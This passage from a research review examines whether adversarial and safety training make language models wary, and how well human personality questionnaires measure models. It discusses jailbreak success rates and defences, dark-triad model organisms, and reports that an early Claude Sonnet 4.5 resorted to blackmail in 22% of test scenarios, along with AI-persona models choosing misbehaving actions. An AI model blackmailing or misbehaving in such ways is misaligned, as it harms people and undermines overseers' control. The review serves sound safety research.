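Here $O$, $N$ and $A$ are openness, neuroticism and agreeableness, measured in standard deviations. The −1.20 means that raising neuroticism by one standard deviation, with the other traits held fixed, multiplies the odds that the answers came from an instruct model by about 0.3. It does not mean that instruct models score 1.2 standard deviations lower on average. The plotted averages differ in the same directions as the coefficients, so the directions are more trustworthy than the sizes. The agreeableness coefficient is the least certain of the three, with a 95% interval from 0.03 to 1.44.

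These results count against the simplest form of the wariness hypothesis. Post-training usually includes training models to refuse harmful requests. If that made them anxious and suspicious, their neuroticism scores should rise and their agreeableness scores should fall, unless something else in post-training outweighed the effect.

Something other than safety training could easily explain the result. The comparison combines every stage of post-training, and much of that training teaches a model to be helpful and pleasant.

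Base models are also a poor baseline for measuring the effects of safety training. A model that picks ratings almost at random averages about 3 on every trait, so any training that teaches it to answer consistently will move its scores. The instruct models' answers varied less than the base models' did on five of the six traits. Part of the fall in neuroticism may therefore come from models learning how to answer a questionnaire.

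The rise in agreeableness is also weak evidence about trust, because only one of the BFI's nine agreeableness items covers it. A model could become less trusting and still score higher on agreeableness if its scores on the other eight items rose enough.

Post-training doesn't always make models sound calmer either. *Gemma Needs Help* (2026) compares base and instruct versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo by what they write instead of how they rate themselves. The researchers took the openings of 20 frustrated replies from the instruct version of Gemma 27B, half of them to impossible number problems, and had every model continue each one 50 times. They conclude that post-training amplified distress in Gemma. But the instruct version of Gemma had written the openings itself, which may have made it easier for it to continue in the same way. Frustration with an impossible puzzle is also quite different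 from distrust of people.

### Chatbots as therapy clients

*When AI Takes the Couch* (Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues, 2025) cast ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini as therapy clients for up to four weeks. The researchers played the therapist, told each model that it could fully trust them, and asked questions from a list written for human clients. The models then filled in about 20 clinical and personality questionnaires, still in the role of client.

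In the first version of the paper, from December 2025, Grok and Gemini described their training as an injury. Grok wrote of a "built-in caution" left over from fine-tuning. Gemini called red teaming "gaslighting on an industrial scale" and wrote that it had learned that "warmth is often a trap". Taken literally, these statements match the general wariness hypothesis. Gemini would now suspect anyone friendly because attackers had been friendly before they attacked.

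When the researchers asked one item at a time, Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 15 out of 21 on the GAD-7, which counts as severe anxiety in a person, and the maximum of 72 on a scale of trauma-related shame. In the same format, ChatGPT scored 12, 7 and 0 on the GAD-7 in its three modes, but it scored 0 in all three when it got the whole questionnaire at once. The paper's prose links ChatGPT's higher anxiety scores to the whole-questionnaire format, but its table shows the opposite. According to Khadangi and colleagues, ChatGPT and Grok often recognised a complete questionnaire, named it and gave answers that indicated few or no symptoms.

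Anthropic's Claude declined to play the client and would not answer the questionnaires as if it were describing an inner life. Claude has also been through a lot of red teaming, so red teaming doesn't always lead a model to describe itself as injured.

Other results from the same questionnaires don't fit an anxious and suspicious respondent. All three chatbots scored high on agreeableness and fairly low on neuroticism, much like the instruct models in Han and colleagues' study. A severely anxious person would be very unlikely to score low on neuroticism. The closest thing to a distrust scale was a measure of hostility, which appears to run from 0 to 1. ChatGPT averaged 0.47 when given one item at a time and 0.48 when given the whole questionnaire, even though this change of format removed its anxiety.

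### How the interviewer changes the score

A much longer July 2026 version of the paper adds 525 controlled sessions with five variants of the same three products. In one experiment, Khadangi and colleagues interviewed the models in four styles, with 25 sessions each. In every session, they asked the same 13 open questions and then gave the GAD-7 one item at a time.

| Interview style | Instructions to the model | Mean GAD-7 score | Moderate or severe |
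|---|---|---|---|
| Warm therapy | You are the client and can fully trust the therapist | 13.1 | 80% |
| Cognitive therapy | You are the client; restate each answer in a more balanced way | 14.0 | 96% |
| Neutral interview | You are a respondent; avoid emotional reassurance | 0.04 | 0% |
| Boundary-setting | Say so if it would be misleading to claim feelings | 0.00 | 0% |

The 80% and 96% are 20 and 24 sessions out of 25. One boundary-setting session gave no ratings, because the model declined every item.

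When the researchers asked afterwards, the models correctly named the GAD-7 in all 100 sessions. Their scores still averaged 13 or 14 under two of the styles and about 0 under the others, so recognising the test can't be enough to produce a healthy score, though the first version of the paper might suggest that it is.

What did cause the difference is less clear. The neutral interview removed both the warmth and the role of client, so it can't separate their effects. The cognitive therapy sessions asked the model 13 times to find a part of its answer that sounded like a "global negative belief", which could have primed it to report anxiety on the test. The boundary-setting instructions were close to a request for a score of zero. Another experiment varied the role and the warmth separately, but it didn't include the GAD-7.

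A shift of 13 points on a 21-point scale is very large for a before-and-after study. It is far larger than the changes caused by rewording or reordering items, and it happened without any training. If adversarial training made a model less willing to play a therapy client, its anxiety score could fall sharply, and researchers might wrongly conclude that the training had made it calmer.

### A stable account or a borrowed role

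Khadangi and colleagues conclude that the models have a stable "alignment conflict schema", meaning that a model keeps describing itself in terms of the same themes, such as training, evaluation, constraint, vigilance and the need to be useful. The emphasis varies by model family, and the interviewer's style determines whether a model expresses the themes as confessions or as technical descriptions. The researchers make no claim about subjective experience.

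The rival explanation is that the models are playing a role. Their training text includes therapy blogs, trauma memoirs, and a lot of writing about how companies train and attack AI systems. A model told that it is both a chatbot and a therapy client can combine both kinds of text.

If the account is stable and specific to the model, it should persist when the model's role changes and differ between companies' models. It might also affect how the model behaves in new conversations on other topics. If the model is playing a role, the feelings in the account should come and go with the instructions, and models trained on similar text should produce similar accounts. A model told that it is another AI should produce that AI's account instead.

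The strongest argument for a stable account is that the themes appeared about as often when each question was asked in a new conversation (standardised difference 0.13, interval −0.15 to 0.41). The expressions of distress therefore didn't depend on the models' earlier answers. But every new conversation began with the same instructions about the model's role, so a role-playing model would also produce these themes consistently.

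The researchers also required models to refer to themselves as "the model" and avoid emotional terms. Shame disappeared from all 175 answers, though 60% still mentioned training. This fits either explanation, because a model asked about its "earliest days" will naturally mention training, which is what those days consisted of.

Some of the themes are already in the questions. One question is about which situations make the model "most cautious or self protective", and another is about a recurring fear. Both would be hard to answer without sounding vigilant. The question about how the model relates to the people who evaluate or rely on it drew out the most themes.

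Two details support the role explanation. First, the three companies' models had very similar profiles of themes, with cosine similarities of 0.947 to 0.971, although the shared questions probably explain some of that. Second, Gemini described a "specific memory" of the "100 Billion Dollar Error", a widely reported mistake about the James Webb telescope in a 2023 advertisement for Bard, an earlier Google chatbot. Gemini 3 much more likely got the story from text than from its own training as an assistant.

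Khadangi and colleagues judge nine of their ten main findings to be consistent with a stable account, but their table marks none of the ten as inconsistent with role-play. Role-play seems the more likely explanation, since it covers the same findings without assuming that a model has a lasting view of its own training.

Separate evidence suggests that training on text about AI can affect how a model plays the role of an AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on different mixtures of text. They told the models they were AI assistants and offered them a choice between a well-behaved action and a misbehaving one. The model trained on ordinary text selected the misbehaving action 45% of the time. The rate fell to 31% when the researchers filtered out most writing about AI, and to 9% when about 1% of the training text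 described well-behaved AI systems.

These models would be well suited to testing the role explanation, because Tice and colleagues gave them all the same post-training. Someone could put the therapy questions to the model trained on very little text about AI. If its answers contained no story of injury, the post-training alone would not be enough to produce one.

Neither explanation makes the therapy sessions good evidence of wary behaviour. The researchers did insert 800 ordinary requests into the interviews, such as working out a train's average speed, and the models fully completed 85.9% of them. That is low for such easy tasks, and some of the answers contained themes from the interview. But the researchers didn't compare these results with results from the same requests outside an interview, or from a model with less safety training.

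### Training the self-description instead

Merzouk and colleagues reversed the experiment by training a model's description of itself and then testing whether the model had become harder to attack. Their method, latent personality alignment (LPA), uses only 66 statements, none of which mentions a harmful request. In each step, the model is instructed to describe itself honestly and then shown an unflattering statement such as "I hold a grudge". As in ordinary LAT, the attacker pushes the model's activations towards the wrong reply, which here is agreement. The update then makes "I do not agree with this statement" more likely.

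After minutes of training on one GPU, Qwen3-8B resisted five kinds of jailbreak as well as direct harmful requests. The method also worked on Mistral 7B, which started with much weaker defences. Eight training steps cut the success rate of direct harmful requests from 79% to 33%, and of GCG attacks from 78% to 3%.

In the matched comparison with LAT, LPA also raised refusals of near-miss prompts by 13 points. The training pushed the model to describe itself as kinder and calmer, but the model also refused more harmless requests. If a questionnaire afterwards showed less worry and more agreeableness, the score would have moved in the opposite direction to the behaviour.

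Merzouk and colleagues don't report any trait scores after training, so we don't know whether this happened. It's plausible because training on questionnaire items can carry over to other questionnaires. *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on items about Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy, together known as the dark triad. Their scores rose on a dark-triad scale that shared no items with the training data. The model trained on psychopathy items averaged 3.58 on the scale's psychopathy part, up from 2.16 before training.

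It is less clear whether the kind personality made the LPA model robust. Merzouk and colleagues also trained an inverted version, which learned to agree with the unflattering statements and disagree with the flattering ones. It could also eventually reach a low attack success rate, but it lost much of its general ability in the process. A hostile self-description evidently doesn't prevent robustness, but a badly damaged model may also fail to give harmful help because it is no longer able to.

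The standard version may have partly learned to say no, because every one of its training replies is the same sentence of disagreement, and refusing a request is a way of disagreeing with it. The instructions also included a sentence saying the model could refuse to answer, but removing it made little difference, and direct requests then succeeded 4% of the time. A balanced trust scale would distinguish a habit of disagreeing from a real rise in agreeableness.

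### Disagreeable users

In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) use a main method that fine-tunes a model on conversations in which sceptical, blunt users talk to an assistant that stays warm and tries to calm things down. The user is therefore the disagreeable one, although the paper seems to contradict the findings above by showing that low agreeableness makes a model safer.

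The first experiment used existing conversations, with 1,431 training examples in each condition. The table shows how often harmful instructions succeeded before fine-tuning, after fine-tuning on a standard set of empathetic conversations, and after fine-tuning on conversations with disagreeable users.

| Model | Before | Empathetic conversations | Disagreeable users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 40.0% | 75.0% | 36.0% |
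| Mistral 7B | 59.7% | 88.3% | 43.3% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 36.7% | 59.0% | 34.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.3% | 89.7% | 51.3% |

Llama improved the most, but Cheung and Yang had used that model and the same test to choose low agreeableness from ten options. Of the other three models, only Mistral improved much. The test has 300 prompts, so the changes for Qwen and SmolLM3 amount to 12 and 7 prompts.

The two sets of conversations also differ in more than how the users behave, so in a second experiment Cheung and Yang had GPT-4o rewrite one set in several ways. Making only the users disagreeable recovered much of the safety lost with ordinary warmth training, but it did not make the models' replies warmer. Making the assistant's replies warm and calming as well kept that safety and made the replies warmer in all four models.

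Merzouk's group therefore doesn't contradict Cheung and Yang about the assistant. LPA trains the model to deny being unpleasant, and Cheung and Yang's full method gives it examples of staying pleasant with unpleasant people. In both cases, the model became more resistant to attack without being trained to be suspicious.

Warm wording isn't the same as trust. Cheung and Yang measured warmth and exam accuracy, but not how often the models refused harmless requests, so over-refusal could account for some of the gain in safety. They didn't give the models a personality questionnaire either.

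One small result suggests a link between nervousness and safety. *PERSONA* (2026) reports that adding a "nervous" vector to Qwen2.5-7B's activations lowered attack success by 4.2 points, to 21.1%. But a vector for low openness lowered it by 4.8 points, so the effect was not specific to nervousness. The experiment also tested only how nervousness affects safety, so it doesn't show whether safety training makes a model nervous.

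### Dark-triad scores after post-training

Tice and colleagues gave their models the TRAIT scenarios before and after post-training, which included some adversarial data. Supervised fine-tuning used 2.15 million conversations, of which 150,000 were safety examples. These came from three collections, including one of jailbreak prompts. The DPO stage used 270,000 pairs of replies, of which 26,000 were about safety.

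Dark-triad scores generally fell. In people, Machiavellianism includes a cynical view of others' motives, so one might expect a model that had become distrustful to score higher on it.

However, a low score on these questions may have little to do with trust. In one psychopathy scenario, a user asks whether it is okay to destroy a rival's business in revenge. The two high-scoring options are to hack into the business and to spread rumours about it. A model trained to refuse harmful requests will reject both, regardless of how much it trusts people.

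As with Han and colleagues' base models, some of the change may also come from learning to answer the questions. Random guessing on TRAIT gives a score of 50%. Tice and colleagues think this explains why the base model with little AI text scored higher on the dark triad than the one trained on ordinary text. Post-training included practice with multiple-choice questions, which could have lowered the scores just by moving models away from guessing.

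The pretraining mixtures affected some dark-triad scores, but most of these differences disappeared after post-training, so post-training clearly has a strong effect on such scores. However, every model received the same safety data, so there is no way to tell how much of the effect came from the jailbreak prompts.

### The missing comparison

A single search of the preprint server arXiv found no study that gives a model a trust or suspicion scale before and after adversarial training and compares its scores with those of a control fine-tune. A wider search might find one.

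*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* is the closest study, with the right design but a different kind of training. It compares GPT-4o's BFI ratings before and after fine-tuning on insecure code, with a copy fine-tuned on secure code as the control. A measure of how steady the answers were fell by 77% after the insecure code and by 57% after the secure code, so only about 20 percentage points of the fall were specific to the insecure code.

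The study mainly measures how steady the answers are and how much they change with the assigned character. Neither measure shows whether the model became more or less trusting, because reversing an item's rating scale leaves both unchanged.

Merzouk and colleagues already have three of the four models the missing study needs: a starting model, a copy trained with LAT and a copy trained with LPA. They could make the fourth, a control, by training another copy only on the harmless examples from the LAT procedure, then give all four a balanced trust scale. The scale would have to leave out any statement used in training. For instance, one variant of LPA trains the model to agree with "I believe that others have good intentions", which would otherwise be a natural item for a trust scale.

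## Whether human scales measure the same thing in models

A trust scale could give a model the same score every time without measuring how much the model trusts anyone. Long experience connects people's questionnaire scores with their behaviour, but we can't assume that the connection holds for language models. The scale is valid here only if a fall in a model's trust score after adversarial training means that the model now relies less on information from people and tools.

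| Link | What has to be true | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Item meaning | The rating depends on what the item describes | The model recognises a personality test and gives the most likeable answer |
| Structure | Trust items rise and fall together, apart from items on other traits | All the items follow one general tone |
| Other measures | The score relates to other tests as it does in people | Distrust and agreeableness rise together |
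| Behaviour | A lower trust score goes with less reliance on others' claims | The score falls and the behaviour stays the same |
| Comparability | The same behaviour earns the same score before and after training | Training changes the answer to an item and nothing else |

### Items with an obvious purpose

Most questionnaire items make it obvious what they measure, as when someone is asked whether they have "a forgiving nature", a sign of agreeableness. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, showed models an item and the definition of a trait or value, and asked whether the item measured it. On four standard questionnaires, the models' average F1 score (1 is perfect) ranged from 0.69 to 0.83. The models were also shown replies to real requests for advice or conversation, which people's ratings had linked to the same traits and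 values, and there the average score was 0.09. A model that can tell what an item measures can answer a whole scale consistently even if it has no tendency to behave that way.

Song and colleagues then rewrote 84 items to hide their purpose. "Is talkative" became a description of someone who keeps a conversation going after others have run out of things to say. On the BFI, the trait an item belonged to explained 49% of the variation in ratings before the rewriting and 24% after. On a questionnaire about values, the share fell from 53% to 43%, which could be due to chance (p = 0.078). Some of the drop may come from changes in meaning, since a talkative person won't always keep a conversation going. But a drop by half is good evidence that much of the apparent consistency on the BFI came from models recognising the items.

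This is a particular problem for wariness because chat training teaches a model which qualities an assistant should have. Han and colleagues cite two 2024 studies (Bodroža et al.; Salecha et al.) in which models tended to describe themselves as unusually agreeable and calm, a pattern psychologists call socially desirable answering. The item "I suspect hidden motives in others" is obviously unflattering, so a model that had become more suspicious might still disagree with it.

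The Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI) has scales meant to detect this. The Lie scale counts claims of improbable virtue, and the Defensiveness scale counts denials of ordinary problems. Vasiliuk and colleagues scored base models and their instruct versions on both scales, with each model playing 100 everyday characters. They scaled the results so that models average 50, with a standard deviation of 10. The table shows eight pairs, with the base model's score first.

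| Model | Cynicism | Lie | Defensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 62 → 50 | 38 → 54 | 39 → 52 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62 → 41 | 42 → 52 | 39 → 54 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 53 → 35 | 46 → 62 | 46 → 62 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48 → 35 | 54 → 67 | 51 → 64 |
| Llama 3 8B | 46 → 41 | 54 → 57 | 53 → 58 |
| Gemma 7B | 44 → 46 | 51 → 42 | 47 → 42 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 38 → 39 | 66 → 59 | 62 → 58 |
| Falcon 7B | 51 → 62 | 54 → 38 | 48 → 36 |

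In all eight pairs, cynicism scores moved in the opposite direction to the Lie and Defensiveness scores. If the scores are taken at face value, the five models that became less cynical also presented themselves more favorably, which would make their low cynicism scores hard to believe.

Another possible explanation is a habit of answering "false." In the original inventory, "false" scores a point on every Lie item and "true" scores a point on every Cynicism item, so a model that answered "false" more often would look both less cynical and less honest. Consistent with this, the Falcon instruct model, which answered "true" 96% of the time, has one of the highest cynicism scores in the table and the lowest Lie score. Socially desirable answering would produce much the same table, and under either explanation, a fall in cynicism would not mean that the model had become more trusting.

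### How the answers fit together

People's answers to Big Five items fall into roughly five groups, usually identified by factor analysis, and the answers within each group rise and fall together. Jung and colleagues cite two studies of personality tests, by Peereboom and colleagues and by Sühr and colleagues, in which the groups found in models' answers looked arbitrary and didn't match the human ones. One likely reason is the tendency to agree with every item, which Meyer and colleagues measured.

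Whole tests do somewhat better. Jung and colleagues predicted from research on people that sexism scores should rise with racism scores, that benevolent sexism (seeing women as pure but in need of protection) should rise with respect for authority, and that hostile sexism should fall as concern for fairness rises. Across 17 models, the correlations were 0.47, 0.43 and −0.37, all in the predicted direction. But with so few models, a correlation must reach about 0.49 to be significant at the 5% level, and none does. The negative correlation is perhaps the most encouraging, because a general habit of agreeing would tend to make it positive.

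Song and colleagues looked for the same structure in a setting closer to ordinary use. They took 104 queries from chatbot conversations and advice forums, each with five possible replies. In earlier work, 681 people had rated how closely the replies matched their own thinking and filled in questionnaires. A reply counted as agreeable if agreeable people tended to identify with it. The researchers then measured the probability that each of eight models assigned to each reply. A model with a stable agreeable trait should assign higher probability to the agreeable replies across many different queries.

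The models' scores showed no such pattern. Grouping the replies by trait or by value explained no more of the variation in the scores than grouping them at random. The replies themselves don't account for this result, at least for values, because grouping by value explained 8.4% of the variation in human ratings of the same replies, against 2.3% expected by chance. That share is small even in people, but it shows that the test could have detected a pattern in the models' scores.

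### What the scores predict

Han and colleagues made the most direct attempt to connect self-ratings with behaviour. They gave 12 instruct models the BFI and a self-regulation questionnaire, followed by their sycophancy test with moral dilemmas and three other tasks adapted from psychology:

- **Risk-taking.** The model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, when good cards earn points and bad ones lose them.
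- **Social bias.** The model pairs names from two social groups with words such as "good" and "bad".
- **Honesty.** The model answers factual questions and rates its confidence, then rates it again on review. One score compares confidence with accuracy, and another compares the two ratings.

About 24% of the associations between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and 52% of those were in the same direction as in people. Only about one in eight of all the associations met both conditions.

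If self-ratings and behaviour were unrelated, about 5% of the associations would be significant by chance. The observed 24% suggests that the ratings are somewhat related to behaviour, unless repeated runs of the same models made the tests too lenient. But only about half of the associations ran in the expected direction. If the same were true of trust, a fall in a model's trust score would be about as likely to accompany more trusting behaviour as less.

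The best results came from large models. The direction matched the human one in 68% of cases for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3 235B, but only Qwen's result was clearly better than chance, and one such result among 12 models isn't very surprising. Neuroticism, the trait closest to worry, had the lowest match rate of all the traits, at 45%.

This may be too harsh a test for a before-and-after study. Human studies compare people who differ from one another. Han and colleagues compared runs of the same model, which differed only in the prompt, the temperature and chance, to see whether runs with higher self-ratings also behaved differently. The runs may have varied too little for the ratings to pick up. Two copies of a model with very different training could differ much more. The tasks also didn't test whether a model relies on a claim it can't check, which is the behaviour a trust scale would need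 to predict.

Human scales have also predicted behaviour poorly in comparisons between models. Jung and colleagues compared models' test scores with how they wrote reference letters for male and female candidates, recommended neighbourhoods to Black and white users, and advised people facing moral dilemmas. For sexism and racism, the correlation between test score and behaviour was negative. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had a low sexism score but described female candidates with many words such as "warm" and "generous", which research on hiring links to discrimination. Within a model family, larger models tended to score lower on racism but show more racial bias in their housing recommendations.

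Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt questionnaire items trigger a model's safety training but reference letters don't. If so, safety training can change a model's answers without changing the behaviour the questionnaire is supposed to measure. A statement such as "Women are too easily offended" resembles the harmful content that models learn to reject. Models might also reject "Other people can't be trusted" for a similar reason.

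Song and colleagues compared each model's ranking of the Big Five traits on the BFI with the ranking implied by its preferred replies. The average correlation was 0.26, while the BFI and its ten-item short form correlated at 0.77. With only five traits to rank, the figures for individual models are very noisy, ranging from −0.50 to 0.90, but the overall gap is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.016). People's questionnaire scores did predict which replies they identified with, so a poor choice of replies doesn't fully explain the weak correlation in models.

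In the MMPI study, Vasiliuk and colleagues did find a link between scores and behaviour. Models' Defensiveness scores correlated at 0.74 and 0.81 with the length of their answers on two reasoning benchmarks. Models with low scores gave only the answer, while those with high scores often explained it as well. This is an odd result, because few people would call a long explanation defensive. Chat training could easily produce both long answers and high Defensiveness scores, so the correlation may be weak evidence of a direct link between them.

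### When training changes what a rating means

Suppose a model rates "I worry about things" at 4 out of 5 and double-checks 30 of every 100 unverified claims. Its developers then give it safety training that happens to include conversations where the assistant explains that it has no feelings. Afterwards the model rates the item at 1 and still double-checks 30 of every 100 unverified claims. Its caution hasn't changed, but a researcher who saw only the questionnaire would conclude that it had become less wary.

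What has failed here is measurement invariance, the requirement that the same level of a trait should lead to the same rating in both groups being compared. A simple model of a rating $x$ is

$$x=\nu+\lambda\eta+\varepsilon$$

where $\eta$ is the trait (here, caution), $\lambda$ is how strongly the item reflects it, $\nu$ is a constant for the item and $\varepsilon$ is noise. If $\lambda$ stays the same, the average change after training is

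$$\Delta x=\Delta\nu+\lambda\,\Delta\eta$$

In the example, $\Delta\eta=0$ and $\Delta\nu=-3$. The questionnaire gives only $\Delta x$, which can't be split into its two parts without other information.

The error can also go the other way. If training taught the model to treat "worry about" as meaning "take seriously", its rating might rise to 5 with no change in behaviour. If the model learned one fixed answer to every question about feelings, $\lambda$ would be zero and the item could not detect any change in caution.

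With people, researchers check for invariance by comparing many members of each group who have the same overall level of the trait. If the two groups still rate an item differently, that item works differently in each group. This check isn't possible with two copies of a model, since each copy counts as a single respondent.

Researchers could instead check the trust scores against behaviour. They could take the starting model and the adversarially trained copy, train each further towards several known levels of distrust, and record how often every version relies on an unverified claim. If versions that behave alike get the same trust score, whichever model they came from, scores from before and after adversarial training can be compared directly. If the adversarially trained versions consistently score a point lower for the same behaviour, researchers could subtract that point from any measured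 drop in trust.

The closest evidence comes from four pairs of base and instruct models tested by Song and colleagues. On the original values questionnaire, the value an item was meant to measure explained 42% of the variation in the base models' ratings and 61% in the instruct models'. When the purpose of the items was disguised, it explained 45% in both. Instruction tuning therefore seems to have changed how models respond to items whose purpose is recognisable, not just how high they score. The increase was smaller for disguised items in all four pairs, but four pairs are too few for this to be statistically significant, and the Big Five Inventory (BFI) didn't show a consistent pattern.

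Instruction tuning also changed questionnaire scores and reply preferences in different ways. Questionnaire scores for socially approved traits and values rose in 11 of 12 comparisons, while the models' preference for the corresponding replies rose in seven and fell in five. Across all ten values, the changes in questionnaire scores were almost unrelated to the changes in preferred replies (average cosine similarity −0.10). These results reflect instruction tuning as a whole, so adversarial training might distort a scale more or less than this. Latent personality alignment would be an extreme case, because Merzouk and colleagues trained on questionnaire items.

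### Prompted characters and simulated respondents

Several studies have found much more favourable results for human scales. Serapio-García and colleagues (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025) gave models a personality test, putting different character descriptions in the prompt to get a sample of respondents. Jung and colleagues, citing the 2023 preprint, report that the study found the test highly reliable and valid for 8 of 18 models.

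Vasiliuk and colleagues also used characters, and added one or more sentences to each that were meant to raise or lower a particular MMPI score. In large instruct models, strong descriptions moved the score in the expected direction 98% to 100% of the time, and opposite descriptions did so 95% to 97% of the time. They conclude that the MMPI is a valid test of personality traits in language models.

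These results show that models understand the items well enough to answer them in character. But some of the descriptions nearly state the answers. The strong version of the cynicism description includes the statement that people are "manipulative, dishonest and unfair", and a model that has just read this needs only reading comprehension to agree that most people will lie to get ahead.

In *AI Psychometrics*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) simulated survey respondents without giving the models characters to play. They gave four older models a survey about Amazon's product recommendations 500 times each. Each run began with a random answer to a random question, and the model then answered the rest with its earlier answers in view. Answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3 met the usual standards for consistency among related questions, as did those from 248 people who took the same survey,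 but Llama 2's answers did not.

The random first answer may explain much of this. After a 7 for "easy to understand", a model will probably give a high number for "easy to use", and after a 2, a low one. In that case, consistent answers show that the model can continue a pattern sensibly.

Li and colleagues' evidence for predictive validity is also limited to how well some answers predict others, since no model bought anything. Answers about how useful and easy to use the recommendations were explained 44% of the variation in answers about intending to buy for GPT-4o, and 60% for people. In people, ease of use had a much larger effect than usefulness (0.65 against 0.22), while in all four models usefulness had the larger effect. The researchers count this as agreement with people because both effects were positive and significant.

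There is a reasonable case for trusting a scale with the ordinary assistant if it gives correct readings for prompted characters, because the assistant is arguably one more character that the model plays. However, the assistant's score can't be checked in the same way. A researcher can compare a prompted character's score with the description they wrote, but nobody has an independent description of the assistant's trust in people, which is what the test was meant to find out. Similarly, a good actor could answer a questionnaire correctly as a paranoid king without revealing how suspicious the actor is.

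A model told to adopt a persona may answer a questionnaire as that person would but not behave as they would. Song and colleagues gave models personas such as an elderly or left-wing person. The models' answers to the 40-item values questionnaire shifted in similar directions to the differences between real groups of people (average cosine similarity 0.60). Their preferred replies to everyday queries also shifted, but in directions unrelated to the human differences (−0.03). Han and colleagues similarly found that a prompt describing a self-controlled character raised models' self-rated self-regulation under all three prompting methods tested but had no significant effect on risk-taking.

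Prompted characters can change what a model does, though. Wu and colleagues used prompts to give models beliefs, such as that they were incapable, and found the predicted behaviour in 14 of 16 combinations of task and model. Whether a character changes behaviour seems to depend on the trait and the task, so each new scale needs its own check.

### Training a known disposition into a model

A better way to check a distrust scale is to train a model to be distrustful and see how its score changes. This avoids one weakness of prompting the model to play a distrustful character, because the context contains no description for it to copy.

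In *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning*, Milano and Marocco (2026) trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B to choose paranoid responses to everyday scenarios. They generated 1,000 scenarios, such as a neighbour glancing at the house, each with two healthy responses and two paranoid ones. The models gave only the number of the response they chose, so they never practised writing suspicious sentences. The researchers trained other copies to pick the healthy responses.

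Given new ambiguous situations, such as people talking quietly nearby, the paranoid Llama assigned threatening interpretations an average probability of 89%, compared with 18% for the healthy copy. The difference is very large, but it doesn't measure the change from an ordinary model, because the healthy copy had itself been trained to see the best in things.

The controls for Qwen are the most useful part of the study. One copy learned to choose responses at random, and another learned to choose negative responses that weren't tied to any disorder. The table shows the average probability that each copy gave to the unhealthy answers on two clinical questionnaires.

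| What the copy learned to choose | Depression questionnaire | Paranoia questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy responses | 13% | 15% |
| Depressed responses | 88% | 26% |
| Paranoid responses | 23% | 92% |
| Random responses | 32% | 36% |
| Negative responses in general | 82% | 66% |

The model trained to be paranoid scored highest on the paranoia questionnaire, as it should if the questionnaire measures paranoia. But the generally negative copy scored 66%, and even random training produced more than twice the healthy copy's score. So a higher score after adversarial training wouldn't be enough to show distrust. The depression questionnaire helps separate paranoia from general negativity, because the paranoid copy scored low on it and the negative copy scored high. A study of wariness should therefore also include a scale of general gloom.

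The test was also fairly easy, because the training and the questionnaires both had the model choose from a list and both dealt with suspicion of other people. Milano and Marocco found signs of a wider change, as the paranoid models also completed open sentences such as "People are" with more negative words. But they didn't test whether these models would ignore a useful email or doubt a user's account of events. A paranoid model might well do both, but so far the score has been linked only to the model's other statements.

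Wu and colleagues connected trained-in dispositions with behaviour, but these were beliefs about the self, not distrust. The six beliefs form three pairs: worthless or worthy, unlovable or lovable, and incapable or capable. They tested two of the trained models on established scales of self-esteem, loneliness, self-efficacy and neuroticism. If the scales worked as they do in people, loneliness scores, for example, should have changed most for the unlovable/lovable pair, and self-efficacy scores for the incapable/capable pair.

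The matching scale moved most for none of the three pairs in Llama 3.1 8B and for only one in Qwen3 8B. Scores rose or fell depending on whether the belief was positive or negative, regardless of its subject. After seeing these disappointing results, the researchers tried a different way of reading the models' answers, and the matching scale then moved most for two of the three pairs in each model. The scales may therefore contain more information than the ratings showed, but a method chosen this way needs testing on new models.

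The trained beliefs affected behaviour. In most of the tests, the "worthless" models voiced their own needs 12 to 15 percentage points less often than the "worthy" ones did. The ordinary rating scales detected a negative change in these models but mostly didn't show what the change was.

This would be less of a problem for a distrust scale if generally negative models also trusted people less, and there is some sign that they do. Wu and colleagues included a trust game, in which a player decides how much money to send to a partner who may return some of it. Behaviour in the game changed with negative beliefs of any kind, as did confidence and the tendency to give up on hard problems. If adversarial training made a model generally negative, its trust score and its trust in others might fall together, but the word "wariness" would still leave out most of the change.

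None of the belief training weakened refusals, and every version still refused 94% to 100% of harmful requests. A model's disposition can evidently change without showing up in its refusal rate, the measure safety teams watch most closely.

### Emotion vectors

Measurements inside a model avoid some of these problems, because the model doesn't have to describe itself. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, about characters who felt that emotion. They calculated a vector for each emotion much as the refusal direction is calculated, by subtracting the model's average activation across all the emotions from its average on stories about that one. They also removed patterns that were common in emotionally neutral text.

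There is better evidence for these vectors than for most questionnaire scores. When a user mentioned taking a painkiller, raising the dose from safe to dangerous while changing almost nothing else in the prompt made the "afraid" vector more active and the "calm" vector less active. The vectors also affect what the model does. Adding the "hostile" vector while the model read about an activity made it less likely to choose that activity, and adding the "blissful" vector made it more likely.

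Anthropic's summary of the research, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), describes similar effects on misbehaviour. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail in 22% of runs in a set of test scenarios. Adding the "desperate" vector raised this rate, and adding the "calm" vector lowered it. Weakening the "nervous" vector also led to more blackmail, so something like hesitation may have been holding the model back.

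The result closest to general wariness is that post-training made vectors such as "broody", "gloomy" and "reflective" more active in Sonnet 4.5, and vectors such as "enthusiastic" and "exasperated" less active. On questionnaires, by contrast, instruct models usually give calmer self-descriptions than base models. The two findings come from different models, so they don't directly conflict. But if both held for one model, post-training would make its self-descriptions calmer while making its gloomier representations more active.

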